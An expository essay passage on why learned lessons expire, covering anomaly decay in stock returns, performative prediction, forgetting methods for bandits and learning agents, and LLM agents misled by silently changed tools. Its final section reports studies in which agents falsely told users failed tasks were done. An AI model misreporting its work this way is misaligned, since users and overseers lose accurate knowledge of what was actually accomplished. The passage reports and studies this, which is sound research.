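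In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) used this gap to study 97 predictors. For most predictors, they built a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorts the fifth with the lowest. They then compared each portfolio's returns over three periods.

| Period | Average length, months | Average return per month | Estimated decline |
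|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor's returns with its own earlier returns. The estimated falls are 0.150 and 0.337 percentage points a month, or 26 and 58 percent of 0.582. The simple averages in the table would give declines of 31 and 55 percent.

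McLean and Pontiff treat 26 percent as an upper limit on the effect of luck, because some investors may have traded on early drafts and pushed returns down before publication. They attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned from the published papers. Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced the returns of every predictor. But after removing what all predictors' returns had in common each month, they still found a 53 percent decline after publication.

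The timing of the decline also suggests that luck wasn't the only cause. Returns that were due to luck should disappear in the first month of new data, but average returns in the first year after the sample were about the same as before. The decline was largest in the third and fourth years after publication, at more than 0.4 percentage points a month. McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for single years are imprecise.

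They also found that returns fell further for predictors with higher original returns. This doesn't help separate the causes, because those predictors probably owed more to luck and were also the most attractive to traders.

### The dispute over false discoveries

Other researchers think luck explains much more. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016) that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false." Their evidence was the large number of attempts, including the 316 factors mentioned earlier. They wanted a new factor to have a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 3 instead of the usual 2.

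They considered McLean and Pontiff's results consistent with statistical bias and suspected that the true decline was larger, because McLean and Pontiff had dropped 12 predictors they couldn't reproduce. However, the main estimate in the final version of the study includes all 97 predictors, and leaving out those 12 changes the declines only to 28 and 59 percent.

*Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) attributes only 10 to 15 percent of published returns to luck. Its simplest model treats each t-statistic as a true value plus noise with a variance of 1. The published values fit a true variance of about 9, so noise makes up a tenth of the total variance and the average published result is about 10 percent too high. The paper also notes that 74 of 207 predictors have a t-statistic above 4, while a researcher testing worthless predictors would need about 16,000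 attempts to find one above 4.

They estimate that returns are about half their original level ten years after the sample ends, and attribute 12 percentage points of the decline to luck and 38 to real change. Their main argument is that a lucky run should end within months rather than fade over a decade, because a predictor's return in one month gives almost no information about its return a few months later. Their curve shows a trailing three-year average, which would make even an immediate fall look gradual at first, but the averaging can't explain why returns keep falling from the third year to the tenth.

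The two sides also use "false" differently. Harvey, Liu and Zhu count 142 of 296 published factors as false discoveries because they are not significant under one strict test. But a real effect can easily fail a strict test. Chen and Zimmermann say Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own statistical model implies that only about 6 percent of published factors have no real effect.

Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. When researchers mechanically tested 29,000 combinations of accounting figures, 33 percent had a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction. If none of the combinations predicted returns, about 5 percent would pass that threshold by chance. Noise can therefore account for at most 5/33, or 15 percent, of the significant results, and a refined version of the calculation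 lowers this limit to 9 percent. Applying the limit to published papers requires assuming that researchers find real effects at least as often as a mechanical search does.

Data from other countries provide another check. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, tested 153 factors across 93 countries and found that 82.4 percent earned a significant return beyond what their exposure to the market explained. They note that anyone who shrinks estimates properly should expect lower returns after publication, even from a real factor. The decline was somewhat larger than their model predicted, and they think trading or data mining could explain the difference.

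The best evidence for luck comes from the decades before the original samples. Chen and Zimmermann cite work by Linnainmaa and Roberts showing that returns were also about half as large then, when nobody could have been trading on the later papers. Chen and Zimmermann reply that markets were different, with fewer of the small, rarely traded stocks on which many predictors depend. Either explanation is possible, because the original researchers hadn't used the earlier data, but those data also come from a different environment.

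The large t-statistics and the international results make it very unlikely that most of these predictors were lucky. The split between luck and change is much less certain. Using McLean and Pontiff's comparison alone, Chen and Zimmermann put luck's share at 0 to 46 percent. These findings concern predictors of which stocks will beat others. Chen and Zimmermann find that luck probably plays a much larger part in attempts to predict the whole market's return.

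Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, find that the median return of about 200 published predictors fell from 0.48 percent a month through 2005 to 0.19 percent afterwards. Excluding the smallest companies, whose shares are hard to trade in quantity, the median fell from 0.26 to 0.07 percent, before trading costs.

They also measured how much the predictors differed from one another after 2005, again without the smallest companies. If the predictors were equally good or equally useless, noise alone would give their t-statistics a variance of about 1. The actual variance was 1.09, so only about 8 percent of it reflects real differences. The best predictor earned 0.66 percent a month. Correcting for noise reduces that to 0.06 percent if the estimate is shrunk toward zero, or to 0.13 percent if it is shrunk toward the group's average.

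Chen and Welch conclude that the predictors were real but that investors' trading eliminated them. That conclusion depends on the older evidence, because the variance after 2005 can't show whether the earlier returns were real. The variance does show that an investor who picks the best performer since 2005 is choosing mostly by luck among lessons that have largely expired.

### When acting on a lesson destroys it

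Traders who act on a reliable signal can make it stop working. Investors call a trade crowded when many of them make it, and a crowded trade earns less.

Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, gives a simple formula for how competition shrinks a trading edge. If an opportunity is worth *a* when nobody trades on it, the edge that remains when *N* traders compete for it is *a*/(*N* + 1). One trader leaves half of it, and nine leave a tenth. Falling returns can't prove crowding, because the edge falls by half if the number of traders rises from one to three, or if *N* stays the same and *a* itself halves. To distinguish the two, an investor needs a separate measure of how many others are trading, such as their holdings.

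McLean and Pontiff have some evidence of this kind. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, betting that the price will fall. During the original sample periods, they had borrowed slightly more of the stocks with the lowest predicted returns than of those with the highest. That gap more than tripled after publication. The returns of newly published predictors also began to move with those of other published predictors and stopped moving with those of unpublished ones. This is what one would expect if the same investors had started trading on all the published predictors.

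*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) gives a less clear result. It compared signs of overfitting across 72 predictors with measures of how easily investors could trade on them. The year of publication alone explained 30 percent of the variation in how far Sharpe ratios fell, while the ease-of-trading measures added little. The effect of publication year could reflect either overfitting or trading by investors, since later researchers may have searched harder and later investors may have reacted faster.

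Computer scientists study the general problem as performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning looks for a model θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Here, the distribution depends on the model and is written D(θ). The quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

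PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model would on the data its own use produces. Retraining it on that data would therefore leave it unchanged.

Suppose an agent learns that one server replies in 2 seconds and another in 6, so it sends all its requests to the first. That server takes 2 + 8x seconds when it receives a share x of the requests, so replies now take 10 seconds. The agent concludes that the lesson has expired and moves everything to the second server. The first server is then idle and fast again, so the agent's next test makes it switch back. By alternating like this, the agent waits 8 seconds on average, compared with 6 if it had always used the second server.

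Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles under certain conditions on the loss, provided the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Otherwise it can cycle, as it does here. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of gradual learning methods, those whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice, reaches stability however the data respond.

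But a stable solution isn't necessarily the best one. If the agent sends half its requests to each server, both take 6 seconds and it has no reason to switch, but it does no better than if it used the second server alone. Sending a quarter to the first server reduces the average to 5.5 seconds. The agent can't find this solution through stricter admission or faster updating, because it has to use a true lesson less often.

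### Evidence that separates the causes

| Evidence | Lucky lesson | Expired lesson | Lesson destroyed by its own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the old period | It fails | It works | It works |
| Start of the decline | First use after selection | Date of the change | As use grows |
| Lessons that depend on the same system | No shared date of failure | They fail together | They may fail together if the system is overloaded |
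| A pause in using the lesson | No recovery | No recovery, unless old conditions return | Likely recovery |

The most direct check is to test the lesson on unused tasks from the old period. For the billing rule, the agent needs a backup of the database from March and 100 questions from that month that were not used to choose the rule. If the rule gets at least 60 right, the agent concludes that the rule used to work. A worthless rule passes this test about 3 percent of the time, and a good one fails it about 1 percent of the time. The agent should also run the test with the language model it used in March, because a newer model might answer the questions differently.

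A lucky early record and a later change can both contribute to the same decline. If the rule's true rate in March was 60 percent, then half the fall from 70 to 50 percent came from luck and half from the change. With only 100 old questions, any estimate of that split would be rough.

Without a backup, the agent can check when the failures began. Suppose the rule succeeded on 70 of its first 100 uses after adoption and 50 of the next 100. Luck in the original selection can't explain the first 100 results, because a worthless rule, which succeeds half the time, would do that well only about once in 25,000 attempts. If the success rate was 50 percent from the first use, luck is more likely, though the environment could have changed between the test and the rule's adoption. The agent should use individual results to find when the failures began, because a moving average blurs the date. Lee points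 out that two neighbouring 36-month averages share 35 months of data.

If every rule that uses the billing table starts to fail in June and the others keep working, the table has probably changed. This evidence is stronger when the agent adopted the rules at different times, because rules chosen together on the same easy batch of questions will all do worse on the next batch, even if nothing has changed.

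An agent can pause a lesson to test whether using it caused the decline. The test works for the server because the agent controls most of the traffic. It would not work for a small investor in a crowded trade, since the other investors would keep making the trade. A company that runs a thousand copies of an agent would have to pause the lesson in most of them.

Knowing the mechanism behind a lesson can also help, but an explanation that seemed plausible when the lesson was adopted is weak evidence. Harvey, Liu and Zhu would set a lower threshold for factors derived from economic theory, because theory leaves less room for data mining. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) tested whether theory makes predictors last longer. After the original samples ended, published predictors earned about as much as predictors found by mechanically searching accounting data. Returns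 declined at least as much for published predictors that researchers had explained as a reward for risk as for the rest, even though investors should have no reason to trade such a reward away.

An explanation of why a lesson expired is more convincing when it predicts which cases will fail. If the company stopped updating the billing table in June, the rule should still give the right country for customers who haven't moved since then, and its new errors should involve customers who have. If the rule never worked, there is no reason to expect its errors to follow that pattern.

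## How much old evidence to keep after a change

Once an agent concludes that its environment has changed, discarding the older results and starting again works if the change is large and new results are plentiful. Just after a change, though, the agent has only a few new results, and their average can be further from the truth than an average that also includes a hundred slightly outdated ones.

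### When old results still help

Suppose an agent has m results from before a change and n from after it. Results vary around the average of their period with variance v, and the two averages differ by d. The agent wants to know the new average. If it uses only the new results, its mean squared error is v/n. If it pools everything, the old results pull its estimate toward the old average by md/(m + n), but the larger sample cuts the variance to v/(m + n). The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

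m²d²/(m + n)² + v/(m + n)

This is less than v/n when

d² < v(1/m + 1/n)

The right-hand side is the variance of the measured difference between the two averages. Pooling is therefore better whenever the true change is smaller than one standard error of that measured difference, so even a real change can be too small to justify discarding the old results.

For a rule with 100 old results, 10 new ones and a success rate near 70 percent, v is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the right-hand side is 0.21 × 0.11 = 0.0231. The square root of 0.0231 is 0.152, so pooling helps if the success rate has changed by less than about 15 percentage points.

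The agent can also give the old results less weight. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives the weights that minimise the expected squared error. After a single break, each old result should count for 1/(1 + m·d²/v) of a new one. The table applies this weight to the rule with 100 old results and 10 new ones, and gives typical errors in percentage points.

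| True change | Error, new results only | Error, all pooled | Error, best weights | New results that the 100 old ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 100 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 46 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 17 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 18.7 | 11.8 | 5 |
| 30 | 14.5 | 27.6 | 13.1 | 2 |

Old results, however many there are, are never more useful than v/d² new ones, where v is the variance of a single result and d is the size of the change. After a change of 20 points, 10,000 old results are about as useful as five new ones.

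The agent doesn't know the true change, d, and its estimate of d has a standard error of 15 points. If nothing has changed, the measured difference will exceed 15 points about a third of the time. If the true change is 20 points, the measured difference will be under 15 points more than a third of the time. An agent that uses this measurement to decide whether to pool or discard old evidence will often choose wrongly.

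The formula for the weights also works with the average of d² over many changes, which an agent can estimate from experience with similar lessons. Suppose the rule succeeded on 70 of the 100 old tasks and 4 of the 10 new ones. Its estimated success rate is 40 percent from the new results alone and 67 percent from all the results pooled. If success rates in this environment typically change by about 20 points, the best weights give an estimate of 50 percent. This assumes that the old 70 percent isn't inflated by having picked the rule for scoring highest among many on those tasks.

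### Choosing a window without knowing the break

Forecasters usually treat the problem as a choice of estimation window, the stretch of recent data they use to fit a model. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that the best window often begins before the change. It should include more old data when the change is small, when there are few new observations, and when the data have become noisier since the change.

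Some of the tested methods don't require knowing the size of the break. One estimates the date of the break and discards everything earlier. Another averages many forecasts without dating the break. The first forecast uses the whole record, the second leaves out the first observation, the third leaves out the first two, and so on. Recent observations are used in every forecast, so they have the most influence on the average.

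The table gives results from 5,000 simulated series of 100 observations in which any change came after the 75th. The figures are changes in squared forecast error compared with weighting all the data equally.

| What changed | Only data after the estimated break | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2% | +3% |
| One coefficient, from 1 to 1.5 | −14% | −21% |
| One coefficient, from 1 to 2 | −60% | −44% |
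| Only the noise, which increased | +21% | +4% |

Discarding old data worked best after the large change, which was easy to date, but averaging did better after the smaller one. Knowing the true date and using only later data would have reduced the error by 25 percent, so much of the loss came from dating the change badly. Pesaran and Timmermann also tried to calculate the ideal window from the estimated date and size of the change. This usually did slightly worse than discarding the old data, because errors in both estimates carried over into the window.

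Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, found that averaging forecasts from different estimation windows beats using a single window for all but the smallest breaks. Averaging also beat some competing methods on weekly returns of 20 equity index futures.

Pesaran and colleagues average the weights that would be best for each possible break date. For a long record, observation t out of T gets a weight roughly proportional to −ln(1 − t/T), with the last two observations weighted equally. Out of 100 observations, the latest gets 4.5 percent of the total weight, the 50th gets 0.7 percent and the 10th gets 0.1 percent. If nothing has changed, using these weights loses about as much precision as throwing away half the record.

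In simulations with 100 observations, the last five of them after the break, a shift of half a standard deviation was too small to date well. Compared with using all the data, discarding data from before the estimated break increased squared errors by 4 percent, while the averaged weights reduced them by 5 percent. When the shift was two standard deviations, discarding reduced squared errors by 68 percent and the averaged weights reduced them by 22 percent.

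When an agent records only successes and failures, a change in its success rate is nearly always closer to half a standard deviation than to two. At a success rate of 70 percent, a single result has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, so a fall of half a standard deviation takes the rate to 47 percent. A fall of two standard deviations would take it below zero.

Pesaran and colleagues then forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For forecasts one quarter ahead, with countries weighted by the size of their economies, using only data from after the estimated breaks gave squared errors 11 percent larger than weighting all the data equally. The averaged weights gave errors about 10 percent smaller than equal weights. But for forecasts four quarters ahead between 2001 and 2006, the averaged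 weights did 32 percent worse than equal weights.

With several breaks, the ideal weights can favour a distant period over the latest one. If results were too high in one earlier period and too low in another, their biases partly cancel. An agent with a few dozen results won't have good enough estimates of every break to use this cancellation.

### Sliding windows and discounting

An agent that expects changes but doesn't want to look for them can forget at a fixed rate. With a sliding window, it averages only the last w results. With exponential discounting, it multiplies the weight of every earlier result by r, a number slightly below 1, each time a new result arrives. The update is simple:

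new estimate = r · old estimate + (1 − r) · latest result

The weights, from the latest result backwards, are proportional to 1, r, r² and so on. The effective sample size is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

(1/(1 − r))² / (1/(1 − r²)) = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

At r = 0.95 this is 1.95/0.05, or 39. A discounted average is then as precise as an ordinary average of 39 results, even if the agent has seen thousands.

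| Discount r | Effective sample size | Standard error at 70% success, points | Tasks after a change until half the weight is on new results | Tasks until 90% is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19 | 10.5 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 7.3 | 14 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 3.2 | 69 | 229 |

A window of 39 results is as precise as a discount of 0.95. The window reacts more slowly at first because it takes 20 tasks to fill half of it with new results, but after 39 tasks it contains no old results.

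A short memory keeps causing mistakes for as long as the agent uses it. Suppose one rule succeeds 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent, nothing ever changes, and the agent tests both on every task. With r = 0.95, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 11 points. The worse rule will have the higher score about 18 percent of the time, so an agent that always follows the higher-scoring rule will lose nearly two successes per 100 tasks. An agent that kept its full record would almost never make this mistake after 1,000 tasks.

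Exponential discounting is close to ideal when the true average drifts by a small random step each period, as Pesaran and colleagues show. The right discount depends on the size of those steps. At a success rate near 70 percent, r = 0.95 suits a rate that moves up or down by a little over 2 percentage points with every task, and r = 0.99 suits steps of about half a point. Few software tools drift by as much as 2 points per task. After a sudden break, the ideal weighting gives one weight to all evidence from before the break and another to all evidence from after it, so exponential discounting is only a compromise.

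Choosing the discount from a short record is risky too. In the growth forecasts, Pesaran and colleagues tuned a discount separately for each country on 40 quarters of earlier data. The squared errors one quarter ahead were 2.6 times those from equal weights. When they instead used the average discount of the nine countries, the errors were 12 percent smaller than with equal weights one quarter ahead, but 45 percent larger four quarters ahead. An agent with many similar lessons would probably also do better by tuning one discount for all of them.

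### When the agent sees only what it tries

Once an agent drops a rule, it gets no new results from that rule, so it can't tell from its record that the rule has improved, however it weights past results. Statisticians study this as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a result only for that option. The agent's regret is the total it loses compared with always picking the option that was best at the time.

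A standard method for stationary environments is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It scores each option as

average result + √(ln t / 2N)

where t is the number of tasks so far and N is the number of times the agent has tried the option. The agent picks the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so an option the agent has rarely tried can win despite a poor average.

Suppose the current rule succeeds 70 percent of the time and a rejected one 40 percent. After 10,000 tasks, an agent using UCB will have tried the rejected rule only about 45 times, and will try it again about once every 1,400 tasks. If that rule starts to work, the agent may take more than a thousand tasks to find out.

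*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two versions of UCB for changing environments. Sliding-window UCB calculates the averages and counts from only the last w tasks, and caps t at w in the bonus. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed, gives older results exponentially smaller weights. In both, the count for a neglected option shrinks, so its bonus grows until the agent tries it again. With a window of 200 tasks, the agent in the example would retry the rejected rule on about 15 of every 200 tasks. It would lose four or five successes by doing so, but it would now retry the rule about every 13 tasks.

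Researchers compared ordinary UCB with two forgetting versions over 10,000 rounds with three options. The first option succeeded 50 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. The third succeeded 40 percent of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeded 90 percent of the time. Ordinary UCB detected the improvement quickly because it had tried the third option so little that the option's bonus was still large. But it took a very long time to return to the first option after round 5,000 because it had built up a long record of success with the third. If an option has succeeded on 90 percent of 2,000 tries, it takes another 8,000 tries at 40 percent to bring its average down to 50 percent. The two forgetting versions switched back much sooner, though the researchers had tuned them for this number of rounds and changes.

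Garivier and Moulines also prove that no method can avoid losses from retrying. In a stationary environment, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of tasks T. Once the environment may change, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. The regret without a change times the possible regret with one is at least T, up to a constant factor. An agent that halves its losses from retrying therefore has to accept about twice the possible loss after a change.

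If the agent knows there will be C changes over T tasks, the best window length is proportional to √(T ln T / C), and regret grows no faster than √(C·T·ln T). With ten times as many changes over the same number of tasks, the window should be about a third as long. If changes keep arriving at a steady rate, the window should stay about the same length, and the agent will keep losing a roughly constant amount per task.

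Counting changes makes less sense when an environment drifts. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) instead set a limit, called the variation budget, on the total change in the options' average rewards. If one option's success rate falls by 20 percentage points, that adds 0.2 to the total, whether the fall happens overnight or over six months. With a fixed budget, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee over T tasks grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average loss per task still shrinks toward zero. If the budget grows in proportion to T, the average loss no longer shrinks toward zero.

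This theory gives little reason to prefer one way of forgetting over another. In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove that restarting at regular intervals, using a sliding window and discounting all achieve the best possible growth rate of regret in the worst case. The choice of restart interval, window length or discount rate matters more, and it depends on a budget that the agent rarely knows. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) removes the need to know the budget with a method called BOB, in which a second bandit algorithm chooses among window lengths according to how well they have worked. In a simulation, BOB's regret was much lower than that of sliding-window UCB.

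An agent's own learning can also change which option is best. *Agent57* (2020), a program that learned to play Atari games, used a simplified sliding-window UCB to choose among more and less exploratory playing styles. The most useful style changed as the program improved.

### Regimes that return

Discounting suits environments that never go back to how they were. But with a daily discount of 0.95, a result from last year's Black Friday has less than a hundred-millionth of the weight of a result from today, so a fraud-detection agent would have to relearn the same lesson every November.

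In 1989 the economist James Hamilton proposed a model for conditions that can return. In the model, the environment is always in one of a few regimes, each with its own outcome probabilities, and it occasionally switches between them. The analyst can't observe the regime directly, so they estimate what each regime is like and how often the environment switches, then update the probability of being in each regime as results arrive. Hamilton applied the model to the American economy, which alternates between growth and recession.

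Suppose a rule succeeds 70 percent of the time in regime A and 30 percent in regime B, and each regime has a 2 percent chance of ending before the next task. The agent is 95 percent sure that it is in regime A. Before the next result, it allows for a switch, which lowers this to 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 93.2 percent. The rule then fails. A failure has a probability of 0.3 in regime A and 0.7 in regime B, so the probability of regime A becomes

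0.932 × 0.3 / (0.932 × 0.3 + 0.068 × 0.7) = 0.85

A second failure in a row lowers it to 69 percent, a third to 48 percent and a fourth to 29 percent. After four failures, the agent can switch to whatever worked in regime B before. If it had erased the old results, it would have only four results to learn from, and its estimate of the success rate would have a standard error of about 23 percentage points.

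An agent should set old evidence aside, record the conditions it came from, and use it again when those conditions seem to have returned. Keeping separate records for each set of conditions, or regime, also prevents one regime's results from biasing the estimates for another, though a regime that has occurred only once may have too few results to be useful. The agent also has to decide how many regimes there are. If it knows only two and the environment enters a third, it will assign the new results to whichever of the two fits better, even if neither fits well, and may do so with high confidence.

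### Letting unused knowledge fade

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a similar problem. Many of these programs estimate the value of each action in each state, which is the total reward they expect after taking it. They update values for the states they visit, so values for other states can stay wrong long after the environment has changed.

Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, add a step that picks states at random and moves their values slightly toward a neutral baseline. If the forgetting rate is f, the update is

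new value = (1 − f) · old value + f · baseline

The program's value estimates all decay toward a baseline, but new experience corrects the estimates for states it keeps visiting. Estimates it never checks drift all the way to the baseline. Unlike discounting every result by age, this preserves knowledge that the program keeps confirming. A high baseline makes neglected states look attractive, so the program returns to explore them. The growing bonus in sliding-window UCB has a similar effect.

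They also derive a limit on the error of an unvisited value. If the old value could now be further from the truth than the baseline is, forgetting everything at once gives the smallest limit. Otherwise, forgetting nothing does. It is unknown which case applies, so in practice the program forgets gradually. The earlier example of 100 old results and 10 new ones favoured a mixture because independent random errors partly cancel. This limit adds the two possible errors, so a mixture of the old value and the baseline can't have a smaller limit than the better of the two.

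Value decay outperformed both the original learning method and periodic resets of the program's network in all six changing environments. In one, a program balanced a pole on a cart while the force available to it gradually declined. Value decay raised its average return from 99 to 394, but PPO, a method that learns only from fresh experience, reached 476. PPO had the highest return in three of the six environments and value decay in two. Value decay had the best average rank, 2.0 to PPO's 2.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

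Value decay didn't reduce performance when the environments stayed the same, and usually improved it. That is encouraging, because forgetting normally reduces performance in an unchanging environment. But the researchers chose the forgetting rate and baseline by trying a few values, which may have made the method look slightly better than it is. Value decay also requires a way to generate realistic states at random, which is hard when states are images or long documents.

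Language-model agents with frozen weights have no such values to decay, and can adapt only by changing what goes into their context. Run and Ding point out that different changes make different parts of the old evidence invalid. If a company changes what counts as a good answer, an agent's notes on which answers earned praise become unreliable, but its notes on what each database query returns are still correct. If the database changes, the opposite may be true. In either case, the agent can drop the outdated part of an old episode and keep the rest. Run and Ding argue that researchers should measure how quickly an agent recovers after a change, how much outdated context harms it, and whether it reuses old context when earlier conditions return. Most existing tests measure only performance on new tasks or improvement with longer prompts.

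Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, studied an environment that changes only partly from day to day. Each day, a simulated agent has to find its way around barriers on a grid to reach food. In a typical setting, a tenth of the barriers move overnight and the food usually stays where it was, so about half the barriers on a week-old map are still in place. In the larger and more obstructed grids, agents that remembered what they had seen, kept those memories up to date and used them to plan routes needed less than a twentieth as many steps as a simple agent that moved toward the smell of food and sometimes at random. The advantage held only while the barriers didn't move too often and the agent's sense of its own position was reasonably accurate.

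## Silent changes in tools and data

An agent can sensibly discount old results only if new results show that something has changed. A changed tool may not produce such results. It can accept a request written the old way, return a success message, and do the wrong thing.

*SilentProbe* (2026) documents this in commercial web services that agents use as tools. In one test, a people-search service received a company-size filter with the range in the wrong format. It ignored the filter, reported success and returned 160,884 records, most of them outside the requested range. A careful caller might have questioned an empty result but would not have questioned a long, plausible list.

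### Experienced agents against beginners

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool changes without notice after an agent has learned to use it. They built small services, including a calendar and a task list, each in two versions that differ in one detail. The calendar's field for an event's participants is called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. Other pairs reverse a priority scale or number the weekdays from Sunday instead of Monday. Real software has similar differences. In some interfaces to Todoist, a to-do list app, priority 1 is the most urgent, while in others it is priority 4.

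Both versions of the calendar tool return "accepted" for every request to create an event. If an agent sends "attendees" to the version that expects "guests", the calendar stores an event without participants. The agent can read the stored event or search the current documentation, but nothing prompts it to do either.

Agents attempted the same final tasks in three conditions. Some had no experience of the service, some had just completed a similar task on the same version (valid experience), and some had completed that task on the other version (outdated experience). The researchers counted only successful earlier tasks, and they tested every change in both directions so that the results would not depend on one version being harder. They used six language models and 12,624 episodes across all their experiments.

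| What the agent could consult | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation that gives a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Documentation that explains the number's meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Documentation that lists the current fields or values | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| A tool definition, already in view, that lists them | 100% | 100% | 49% |

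The first row shows that experience can help or hurt. Agents without experience assumed the usual convention, in which January is month 1. They always succeeded when that was correct, but only 40 percent of the time when January was month 0. Agents with valid experience had learned what the numbers meant from the earlier task, and their success rate was 100 percent. When the meaning had changed since the earlier task, every agent with experience began by using the old meaning, and success was 40 points lower than with no experience.

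In the last row, the agent didn't need to search, because the definition it could already see listed "guests". It still wrote "attendees" in about two-thirds of the runs with this change.

Agents did worse the more experience they had with the old version, succeeding 46 percent of the time after one earlier task, 33 percent after three, and 26 percent after ten. Keeping the experience in notes or reusable scripts helped somewhat. On tasks that required information from the earlier session, outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 points when agents could see the whole conversation and by 20 to 30 points when they had only their notes or scripts.

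### Why experienced agents stop checking

Agents without experience always searched the documentation before their first attempt when it was the only source for the field names, and 70 percent did so when a number had changed its meaning. At most 6 percent of experienced agents searched first, whether or not their experience was still valid. One model noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field but used the field anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

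Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembled one the agent retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They called this experience-following. They studied three agents: one answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks.

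An agent that imitates its past attempts can repeat mistakes as well as successes. The health-records agent answered 17 percent of questions correctly with a fixed set of 100 records. When it stored every attempt, accuracy fell to 13 percent, and when it stored only correct attempts, accuracy rose to 39 percent. But storing only correct attempts can't prevent the failures in the calendar experiment, where every stored record was correct when the agent made it. Xiong and colleagues tested a shift from one group of tasks to another, but without changing the tools.

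Experience-following fits what Xu and colleagues observed, though they did not establish why the agents stopped checking. The agents mentioned their earlier task about equally often whether its lessons still applied or were outdated, so a person reading their reasoning could not easily have told which lessons to distrust.

### A record that shows no decline

Statistical break detection works only if results look different after the change. In the runs with complete documentation, 348 attempts with outdated experience failed, and in 347 of them the agent told the user the task was done. With incomplete documentation, agents reported success in 92 percent of failed attempts.

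An agent that learns from its own reports therefore sees little or no change. Suppose it normally succeeds on 99 percent of tasks, and a silent change lowers this to 23 percent. If it still reports 92 percent of its failures as successes, its recorded success rate falls only to about 94 percent. At one false alarm per 1,000 tasks, detecting the real fall would take two or three tasks by the delay formula, but detecting the recorded fall would take about 120. If the agent reports every failure as a success, its records look the same before and after the change, and no statistical method can detect the change from them. Each misreported failure also goes into the agent's notes as a success, which makes the expired lesson look more reliable.

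"Accepted" is the wrong outcome to judge by, because it means only that the service received the request. The stored event is what matters, and agents that looked at it usually recovered. In runs where the tool definition showed the change or the documentation explained it, 97 agents used the old form and then read back what the service had stored, and 94 of them corrected the mistake. Another 184 used the old form without reading back the result, and 183 of them failed. Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result and succeeded in all of these runs, while MiniMax-M3 never read back a result and succeeded in 5 percent.

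### What the remedies cost

Xu and colleagues then gave various kinds of help to agents with outdated experience. For comparison, agents with valid experience succeeded every time and needed about three model calls per task.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | – | – |
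| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | – | – |
| The same instruction, in the user's request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Full documentation in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 | – | – |
| Full documentation in the tool description | 55% | 3.6 | – | – |
| Full documentation in the user's request | 99% | 2.9 | – | – |
| Service returns the stored object after each write | 79% | 4.6 | – | – |
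| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

Telling the agents about the update barely helped, even though the notice pointed them to the documentation. The instruction in the system prompt made things worse. Nearly all agents followed it during the earlier task, but only 4 percent followed it again during the final task. Putting the same words next to the request made every agent look at the documentation.

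Reading the documentation solves the problem only if it contains the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent read it, but 75 percent still failed. When nothing had changed, reading the documentation increased model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 for agents with valid experience, and they had to process 40 percent more text.

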